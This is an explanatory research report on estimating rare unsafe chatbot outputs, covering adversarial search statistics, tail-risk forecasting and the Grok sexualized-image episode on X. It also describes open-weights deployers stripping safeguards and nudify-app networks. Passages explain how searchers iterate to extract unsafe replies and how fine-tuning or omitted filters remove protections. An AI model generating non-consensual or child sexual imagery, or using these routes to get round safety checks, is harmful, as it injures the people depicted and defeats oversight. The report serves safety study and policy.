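The table does not include the work of separating the unsafe replies from the harmless ones. Suppose the searcher uses a classifier that flags 4% of harmless replies, which is about the rate at which Dinan and colleagues' classifier flagged harmless Wikipedia comments. Among 30,000 replies from a model that fails once in 10,000 tries, it would flag about 1,200 harmless replies and two or three unsafe ones. The searcher would need an afternoon to read them all.

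*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring safety by the number of replies a model generates to a given request until one is unsafe. If each reply independently has a probability *p* of being unsafe, the average is 1/*p*, or 10,000 replies for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The measure also applies to people who mean no harm, and the paper gives the example of a user who asks for a joke that would make his grandfather laugh. He will usually get a harmless one, but if enough people ask, somebody may get a joke that demeans a minority.

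### What a clean test rules out

If a developer tests 1,000 inputs and gets no unsafe reply, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Clean tests give little assurance against someone searching for an unsafe reply. After *n* clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, and at that rate someone who makes *n* random tries has a 95% chance of finding an unsafe reply. So after 1,000 clean tests, a stranger could still have a 95% chance of finding one within 1,000 tries. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 clean tests.

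The rule of three is well established in medicine, where a trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends using it and also checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. That check matters because a weak test can make the failure rate look too low. The blocklist flagged none of Multi-Modal BlenderBot's roughly 5,000 opening remarks, so the rule would put the failure rate below 0.06%, far under the classifier's figure for the same remarks.

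The tests must also be independent and resemble what the searcher will try. Testing a thousand nearly identical beach photographs reveals far less than testing a thousand varied ones. Dialogue makes this harder because a developer with 1,000 photographs and 1,000 opening remarks can form a million pairs. If the harm lies in the combination, testing each photograph with a single remark covers only a thousandth of them. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie et al., 2021) notes that its own safety tests can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that there are none.

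A test that finds no failures is still some evidence of a lower failure rate. Kaur (2026) calculates how much in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company. If a developer uses 520 prompts to test whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. The same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3 when the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%.

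Kaur argues that when failures are rare, a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones is more useful than a larger test. If a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A developer would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to raise the odds that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by the same factor. The testers' percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real ones by testing the team on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A team that breaks every model it tries provides no evidence about which models are safer.

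### Why an average failure rate misleads

Two models can each fail on 1% of tries in different ways. One might have a 1% chance of replying unsafely to any input, while the other always replies unsafely to one input in 100 and never to the rest. A test that tries each input once would give much the same result for both. But someone who gets an unsafe reply from the first model must try about 100 more times to get another, while someone who gets one from the second can reuse the same input every time. They may also find that input much sooner if they can guess what kind of photograph causes unsafe replies.

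Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five open-weights text models. They first collected one reply to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. They then allowed some randomness in word choice, as chat services commonly do, and collected 10,000 replies to each request. An AI judge decided which replies were harmful.

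| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B with one reply per request, but the difference is large in the longer test. The risk is also spread unevenly across requests. Of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, 82% never drew a harmful reply in 10,000 tries, whereas practically all of them would have if each had carried the same 0.3% risk on each try.

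The judge's mistakes may inflate the last column. If it wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to fail for that reason alone. Its real error rate is probably much lower, at least on replies like Olmo's, because for most of Olmo's requests it marked none of the 10,000 replies as harmful.

Rewording a request can make more difference than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models, and found that this could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. For a 95% chance of success, a searcher would need about three million tries with the original and 15 with the reworded version.

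These were text models. Someone probing a multimodal chat model can vary the image as well as the text, so they have more inputs to try and the developer has more to test.

### Searchers who learn from each try

A person who wants an unsafe reply notices which attempts came close and changes the next one accordingly. Suppose his chance of success starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows by 1% of its current value with every try. He reaches a 95% chance of having succeeded after about 570 tries, compared with about 30,000 if his chance stayed at 1 in 10,000. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that even slow learning can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Davidov and colleagues also point out that when someone keeps revising his input, the chance of an unsafe reply changes over time, so the usual estimates of a fixed failure rate are no longer valid.

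In *Build it Break it Fix it*, crowdworkers tried to fool a safety classifier that the researchers kept retraining, and they had a small chance to learn in this way. Dinan and colleagues let them earn five points in a round, with two tries at each point. After each try, the workers saw how the classifier had labelled their message, to help them find its weaknesses. Each round ended when the researchers had 1,000 successful messages. In later rounds, a message had to fool both the newest classifier and the original one.

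| Round | Messages that got past | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 18.3% | 1.60 |

The repairs raised the average number of messages a worker needed per success from 1.3 in the first round to 5.5 in the third. That is still not many, and these were ordinary crowdworkers who earned no money for their points. In the fourth round, which included dialogue context, they succeeded more easily than in the third, although they faced the best classifier so far.

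The scores do not show the workers learning from their first tries. If each message in the first round had a 74.3% chance of getting past, regardless of what came before, two tries would succeed 93% of the time, for an average score of 4.67. The same calculation gives 2.63 for the second round and 1.66 for the third. The actual scores were slightly lower each time. But one repeat is very little practice, and a determined searcher can have thousands. (The published figures for the fourth round conflict, since the reported 76.8% of messages getting past would imply an average score of about 4.7, not 2.89.)

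Training on messages from deliberate attacks also made a classifier better at resisting further attacks. On a test of such messages, the final classifier had an F1 score of 67.6, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of offensive messages that people had written without trying to fool a classifier. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, however, the final classifier scored 78.0, lower than the original classifier's 83.3.

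The workers had an easier task than someone searching for an unsafe image and dialogue. They wrote the offensive text themselves and only had to get it past a filter, while the searcher must get the chat model to write it.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

No developer can run a billion tests before a release, but a small test may help predict what a larger one would find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Even if every reply in the test is harmless, some requests will have a higher elicitation probability than others.

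They then estimate how risky the worst request will be as the number of requests grows. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. In their data, the extreme values approximately follow

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants. They fit this curve to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to larger *n*. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

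For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, with a tenfold increase in requests. Each further tenfold increase is forecast to shrink it by another third, to −2.67 and then −1.78. That gives a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had collected one reply to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failures.

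Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and on the base models behind them. They generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also report a lower figure, 72%, for their forecasts of the riskiest request. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the requests. This improvement is valuable because a forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence.

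Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This is quick to compute but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead generated replies and counted those that contained a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

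Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any reply that their judge classifies as harmful, instead of relying on a fixed sentence. From 30% of their reworded requests, they could reliably predict how risky the worst of the other 70% would be. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which its developer has. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers another way to predict an attacker's success over many tries from a small number of them.

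The main weakness of these forecasts is the assumption that future requests will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues assumed that searchers do not adapt, but acknowledge that real ones may. The forecasts are likely to be too low for searchers who do. The researchers also checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while a popular service may handle billions a day. They expect the curve to continue, but this is hard to verify before release. The tests used only text, so it is unknown whether the same curve fits pairs of images and dialogues.

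For ordinary use, OpenAI has a more direct method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, run a new model on earlier conversations and count how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents it as a complement to adversarial tests. A developer that doesn't run its own service has no such conversations, and past conversations are a poor guide to what a new and determined searcher will try.

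In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note that deployment simulation becomes imprecise when failures are very rare, whereas adversarial search can find rare failures but does not measure how likely they are. They propose a method that finds rare failures and estimates their probability, and they tested it on a less serious fault, excessively long replies. The estimates varied substantially with how they generated the inputs. A failure rate therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model, and a developer who publishes one should also explain where the inputs came from.

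### What the searcher wants

Someone who wants to embarrass the developer, perhaps just for fun, needs only one unsafe reply. He can discard thousands of harmless replies and publish a screenshot of the unsafe one. His chance of getting at least one can be high even if no single input is particularly risky. If each try has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one in 100,000 tries is 86%. Lowering the failure rate delays him, but a popular model will have many people trying.

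Someone who wants the content itself may need a lot of it, such as insults to post under other people's photographs. Collecting 1,000 unsafe replies takes 1,000/*p* tries on average, where *p* is the failure rate. That is about 10,000 tries at 9.82%, and 10 million at 1 in 10,000. A low failure rate therefore protects better against bulk collection than against embarrassment, unless the person finds an input that works nearly every time. Someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one reply, but it has to be correct, and they may not know enough to judge whether it is.

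Harming other users of a service that somebody else runs is harder. The searcher needs an input that works in another person's conversation, where he controls at most part of what the model receives. An unsafe reply that appears once in 10,000 tries is of little use to him, so he needs one of the worst inputs, and it must work reliably. An image that works on one model sometimes works on others, especially closely related ones, but often it does not. He avoids most of these difficulties if he runs the model himself.

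## What happened when chatbots that handle images reached the public?

The best-known early case of a chatbot going wrong in public was Tay, a text chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay wrote like a young adult and learned from its conversations, and users taught it to post racist and homophobic messages. Microsoft shut it down less than 24 hours after launch, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016).

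According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft apologized and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate "malicious intent". On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. The chatbot posted about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again.

Tay's users corrupted it for everyone because it learned from what they told it. Multi-Modal BlenderBot does not learn while people chat with it, so users could not corrupt it for others in this way. But Tay showed how little time an operator may have to react, and Shuster and colleagues had it as a precedent when they warned about bad actors. Meta was more careful in 2022, setting rules for users of its BlenderBot 3 demonstration.

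### How image editing on X opened and closed

The largest public case so far involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). At the time, xAI also owned X, formerly Twitter, where Grok has its own account. Users can mention that account in a reply to any post, including one with somebody else's photo, and Grok answers publicly. Grok can also generate images and alter photos, whereas Multi-Modal BlenderBot only wrote text.

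The table shows how access changed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI adds a mode for adult images, including full nudity, to Grok's own website |
| 29 December 2025 | X offers users a feature that alters real photos |
| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits image-making through the Grok account to paying subscribers |
| 14 or 15 January | X announces a block on using the Grok account to show real people in revealing clothing |
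| Early 2026 | xAI announces a similar block for Grok's own website and app |
| By October 2026 | SpaceXAI blocks pornographic images for UK users of the website and app |

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-governmental organization AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people in photos were already becoming more common on X during December. X introduced the editing feature to its users on 29 December, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk posted a revealing picture of himself that Grok had made.

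Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The feature and the post came too close together to tell from these totals how much each contributed to the increase.

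Microsoft withdrew Tay within about a day, but X took ten or eleven days after launching the feature to restrict it, and about another week to announce a second restriction.

### What users asked for

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the case, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account between 25 December and 1 January. A language model classified at least a quarter of them as requests for images. About 95% of the mentions were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. These two figures cover all mentions, including ordinary questions, but they show how easily people could use Grok on other people's posts.

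Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok produced in the same period and had one of Google's Gemini models describe them. The model classified 53% as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear, and 81% of those people as women. It recognized public figures in only 6% of all the images, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

About 8,500 accounts had requested the 20,000 images, so the requests came from many people rather than a few obsessive ones, although some of them asked for harmless pictures. Bouchaud estimated from profile photos and first names that about 83% of the requesters were men. This estimate is rough because only about 30% of the profile photos showed a face and 27% of the usernames included a first name.

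*Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined a set of 1,625 abusive requests. Of these, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualized. Because the set included only abusive requests, the figures describe what abusive users wanted, but not how common those users were.

AI Forensics points out that users could get these images with simple requests, without having to get around any safeguard. Bouchaud also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among the images, so the weakness extended beyond sexual material.

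The previous section's calculations about adversarial search assumed that each person searches alone and starts with no knowledge. But the Grok account on X posted its results publicly, so anyone could see a successful request and copy it. A weakness that one person finds can then become widely known within hours.

The victims were often people who had taken no part in the conversation. If Multi-Modal BlenderBot had replied under strangers' photos in the same way, it could have insulted the people in them, but it could not have produced a realistic picture for others to save and share.

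### Three estimates of the scale

Like Bouchaud and the New York Times, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online hate, estimated the share of sexualized images.

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the images examined | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
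| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million out of 4.4 million | 3.0 million out of 4.6 million |

All three analyses give a similar figure for women, and CCDH's overall share is higher mainly because it counted other people as well. In Bouchaud's sample, women in minimal attire appeared in about 43% of the images (81% of 53%). The Independent reports that CCDH's total included almost two million images of women, which is also a little over 40% of 4.6 million.

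This agreement is reassuring because Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over the way it collected data from X for research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The New York Times used a different method and a much larger sample, and its result does not suggest that CCDH exaggerated.

Sampling error would shift CCDH's overall estimate of three million sexualized images by only about 30,000 either way. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in a random sample of 20,000.

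Labelling mistakes could matter much more. All three analyses relied on AI models to classify images, with some checks by people. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and confirmed the model's shares, but a check of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Conger and colleagues explain that CCDH's count included any image of a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear, as well as some other sexual depictions. CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Three million is not a count of victims, because some users may have altered photos of themselves and one person may appear in many images.

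The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,338. With so few cases, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age would add to the uncertainty. Among images that appeared to show someone aged 18 or under, Bouchaud found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. If such images were as common across all 4.6 million images as in Bouchaud's sample, the total would be about 7,000. The two analyses covered different dates and used different definitions, so the gap does not mean that either is wrong.

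Some accounts leave out the uncertainty in this number. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the central estimate, not a minimum. The estimate also counts images that look sexualized, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even 7,000 images in 11 days would be more than 600 a day.

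For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The forum hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The newspaper estimates that Grok produced an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so it would have passed 43,000 in about five hours. A still image usually takes less effort than a video, but the forum took years to build its collection, and its users had to seek it out.

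### What the restrictions changed

X's first restriction mainly reduced the number of people who could make images. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for a subscription, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. But subscribers could still make the same images, and anyone willing to pay could subscribe. Requiring payment might deter some people by making them easier to identify. AI Forensics still criticized X for making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

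The second restriction limited what Grok would produce. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to less than 10%. It is hard to say what caused the fall. AI Forensics measured it at about the time X announced the new block, or just before, so X may have introduced some safeguards earlier. The mix of users had also changed, because only subscribers could still make images.

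Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction Grok ignored most requests for the kind of picture X had named, but still produced some similar pictures. Filters often have this weakness when their makers define the harm by a few examples. On 15 January, people could also still view on X 29% of the sexualized images of children that CCDH had found in its sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

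The same company ran Grok on X and on Grok's own website and app, but with different restrictions. In mid-January, when the share of revealing images on X had already dropped, AI Forensics found that people could still use the website and app to make far more explicit images. In the roughly 2,000 Grok conversations it examined, the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. xAI advertised adult content there, so this does not show that most of it was abusive. But AI Forensics also found sexual deepfakes and pictures of people who looked like minors, and it passed these to the French authorities.

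The British media regulator Ofcom says xAI later blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the website and app too. The block was incomplete. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* mentions a Reuters test in which Grok still produced sexualized images of people, even when the reporters said the subjects had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Some of these may have been old images that xAI had failed to remove.

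### Why these shares are not failure rates

The 53% and 65% figures are shares of the images Grok produced, not of the requests it received, and refused requests produce no images. The figures therefore depend on both how many people made abusive requests and how often Grok refused them.

Suppose a share *a* of all requests is abusive, and the system refuses a share *r* of the abusive requests and none of the others. The share of abusive images among those it produces is then

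a(1 − r) / (1 − ar).

Very different systems can give a result of 53%.

| Abusive requests, *a* | Share of them refused, *r* | Failure rate on abusive requests | Abusive share of images produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| 69% | 50% | 50% | about 53% |
| 92% | 90% | 10% | about 53% |

The first row is probably closest to what happened on X, given how easily people got what they asked for. But that judgment is based on individual examples and can't be inferred from the 53% figure.

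By the same formula, the fall to 10% in January would mean that Grok was refusing about 90% of abusive requests, if 53% of all requests were still abusive. If many abusive users had given up or lost access, the true refusal rate would be lower. Measuring it would require sending the same set of requests to the system before and after the change and counting the refusals.

The same limitation applies to Tay, whose offensive posts don't show how often it replied decently to others. Public cases are much better evidence of how fast misuse can spread and how many people will join in. A laboratory test can't measure either, because it has no audience and no crowd of users who copy each other.

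These cases also tend to overrepresent failures. Journalists and researchers investigated Grok because something had gone badly wrong, and a service whose safeguards work rarely makes the news. Tay and Grok alone don't show that every public chatbot will end up like them.

### What the company said

Musk first responded by putting the responsibility on users, writing on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms of service also make users responsible for what they generate. This is partly reasonable, since users asked for the pictures. But a company that runs a hosted service can see what its system produces and can change it, and the problem was public by 3 January.

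The Grok account had already posted an apology on 28 December for sexualized images of two girls. The chatbot generated that text, so it is not evidence of what the company knew or intended, although news reports sometimes treat such posts as admissions.

When X announced its second restriction, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered questions from the New York Times. On 6 January, X's head of product had reported the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. This shows that the company had a commercial reason to act slowly, though it does not prove that X tolerated the abuse for the sake of traffic.

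Vergnolle argues that the company had failed to prepare. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and she found that none of its three reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at only two or three people for most of 2025. If that figure is right, the team was tiny for a product with tens of millions of users. Her full study is not yet published, and X may dispute her reading of the law.

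### What came of the investigations

Authorities in several countries acted within weeks. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January. According to Clubic, SpaceX later put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing with the American financial regulator, as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

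The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the questions it is examining, including whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing functions that could greatly change those risks. These two questions concern what X did before release, so X cannot settle them by pointing to its later restrictions.

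The Commission had not announced a decision when Vergnolle wrote about the case on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photos took effect. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, as infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* notes, under the same law as the Grok investigation but before that investigation began.

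Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January under Britain's Online Safety Act, which allows it to fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) listed the case as open on 14 October, with no finding on whether X had broken the law. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties concerning illegal content. It had dropped the questions about protecting children from pornography, at least for now, after X fixed an age-check fault that had little to do with Grok.

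Ofcom could not investigate the making of illegal images on Grok's own website and app, because the Act does not fully cover chatbots, but it persuaded SpaceXAI to add restrictions. In its October update, Ofcom reports that the company now prevents people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic images on either. The company also stopped its companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

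## What can go wrong when someone else runs the model?

SpaceXAI developed and ran Grok, so regulators and reporters could press one company to change what the model produced. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over what the model produces, and may never learn who runs it or what they use it for.

Shuster and colleagues warned that bad actors might run their model in a setting that exploits its weaknesses, but deployers can cause harm for several reasons. Some want the unsafe output, perhaps to sell it. Others mean well but put the model in front of children or people in crisis without considering the risks. Others know the model needs safeguards but leave them out to save money. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these reasons explains a missing filter.

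### What a deployer can switch off

Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights, such as declining dangerous requests. Others exist only in the software around the model, and a deployer who runs their own copy decides whether to use them.

| Safeguard | What it does | What a deployer with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Makes unsafe replies less likely | Weaken it by fine-tuning |
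| Control string | Steers the tone or content of replies | Change it or leave it out |
| Filter on inputs or replies | Blocks whatever a classifier or blocklist flags | Leave it out |
| Usage limits and age checks | Restrict who can use the model, and how much | Set them at any level, or not at all |
| Logs and user reports | Reveal failures after they happen | Keep none, or never read them |

Style is an optional input to Shuster and colleagues' model, so a deployer can replace the pleasant style with "Cruel". With that setting, the classifier flagged almost every opening remark.

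A filter protects people only if deployers run it. Suppose it catches a share *c* of unsafe outputs, and the deployers who run it account for a share *s* of all the unsafe outputs that deployers' models generate. The filter then stops *s* × *c* of the total. If it catches 86%, as one ParlAI classifier did in a test, but *s* is only 3%, it stops about 2.6% of unsafe outputs. Even a perfect filter would stop only 3%, so improving its accuracy would hardly help.

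The 3% comes from a real audit, although it measured something slightly different. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Spaces, free demonstrations on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that let anyone try a model in a web browser. They collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, then had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% had code that checked the output, and none had code that checked the user's text or picture. The few that checked anything typically used a checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, an open-weights image generator, so including a filter with a model may help a little.

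The audit covered code written by each Space's author, so it would have missed safeguards trained into the model itself. The language model may also have misread some of the code. The 3% is a share of popular Spaces, not of unsafe outputs, so the calculation above is only an illustration. The audited Spaces generated images and videos, but their authors' habit of neglecting filters could easily extend to chat models.

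Missing filters matter more when the models themselves comply with abusive requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces and gave each one a plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine complied, and getting the images took no special skill. The nine were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share among similar models could be anywhere from about 40% to 97% because so few were tested.

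Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent. But according to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, Bouchaud said the company applied no platform-wide safeguards and left safeguards to each Space's developer.

### What people ask of an unguarded model

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted from such tools. The Spaces recorded every request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

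Another AI model classified 73% of the requests as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its answers by hand. Of those requests, 83% (about 61% of all requests) were to undress or sexualize a person in the user's picture. The researchers' percentages work out to about 53 requests that week targeting a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognizable people, so most involved people who were not famous, though some of the pictures may have been AI-generated.

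The researchers in this experiment counted the requests directly, whereas the studies of Grok counted only the images it produced.

The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. That is reasonable, but another bias may inflate the figure. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and removing duplicates may not catch the new version. The researchers also recorded nothing that would identify users, which protected people's privacy but means we don't know how many people sent the requests.

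The 73% figure would not carry over to a chat model that only writes text, because such a model can't supply what these people wanted. But a similar pattern may well arise, because people refused by guarded services have a reason to look for an unguarded one, while people with ordinary requests can use almost any service. A deployer who runs a model without safeguards can therefore expect a worse mix of requests than a mainstream service gets.

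### Deployers who want the unsafe output

A man surnamed Zhang ran a small business in China selling software for undressing people in photos, according to Global Times' *China’s AI rules hold developers accountable as ‘undressing’ tool misuse sparks alarm*. He made the software by altering existing AI systems, which he had not developed, and training them for the purpose. His first online group attracted more than 27,000 members, and he made more than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) between August 2023 and June 2025. A Beijing court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

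The Chinese state-owned newspaper says thousands of people paid him. He charged roughly 60 to 168 yuan, so 100,000 yuan would take 600 to 1,700 sales. He therefore had either large costs or fewer customers than the newspaper says. Even so, one person with no model of his own supplied a tool to hundreds of others. He also sold tutorials, so his customers did not need his skills.

A deployer can also keep the tool and sell only its output. Global Times reports that a technology worker surnamed Bai made nearly 7,000 fake nude images of students, teachers and female colleagues and sold them to 351 people. A court sentenced him to three years.

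Danish journalists revealed a much larger operation in September 2026, and Wired published a fuller investigation in November with AI Forensics and the security company Infoblox. One of the operation's apps, Viefur, offered to dress up photos of pets. Clubic's *Des applications IA cachaient des outils de deepfakes sexuels sur l’App Store* reports that the app also contained a hidden tool that put real people into pornographic videos. Other apps in the network posed as language tutors or workout coaches.

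Bouchaud, who led the research at AI Forensics, examined the apps' code and found a list of related apps and web domains. This is good evidence that they are part of one operation, since separate businesses would have little reason to list each other. The researchers traced them to Chinese-language developers and a company registered in Hong Kong, KeLing Technology Limited.

The network includes more than 400 apps and websites, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*. The researchers found 27 of the apps on Google Play in September, with more than 350,000 downloads in total, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*. Apple removed 19 apps from its store after Wired contacted the company. The download total doesn't show how many people abused the tools, because it includes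 people who wanted only harmless edits and leaves out those who used Apple's store or the websites.

Apps discovered earlier may have reached many more people. Gangwar mentions about 38 "nudify" apps in the two stores earlier in 2026, with a combined 483 million downloads. Many of those downloads were probably for harmless photo editing, so this figure is also a poor measure of how much abuse occurred.

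The operators continued despite several attempts to stop them. Apple had approved their apps, but says the apps changed after its review. Meta banned KeLing from advertising in 2025, but Clubic reports that KeLing kept buying advertisements by other means. After receiving the list of domains from Wired, Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked advertisements for 209 apps.

Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11 000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* reports at least 11,336 ads for undressing websites on Meta's platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but people may have seen them before then. The true number was probably much higher, since Clubic attributes tens of thousands of ads to the KeLing network alone.

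A few operators may be responsible for much of this market. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online harms, found that small numbers of connected operators often run many of the websites and share the same hosting. The 400 apps and websites may therefore have fewer than 400 deployers, which should make enforcement easier, but ISD also found that the operators' arrangements for hosting, branding and jurisdiction help them evade it.

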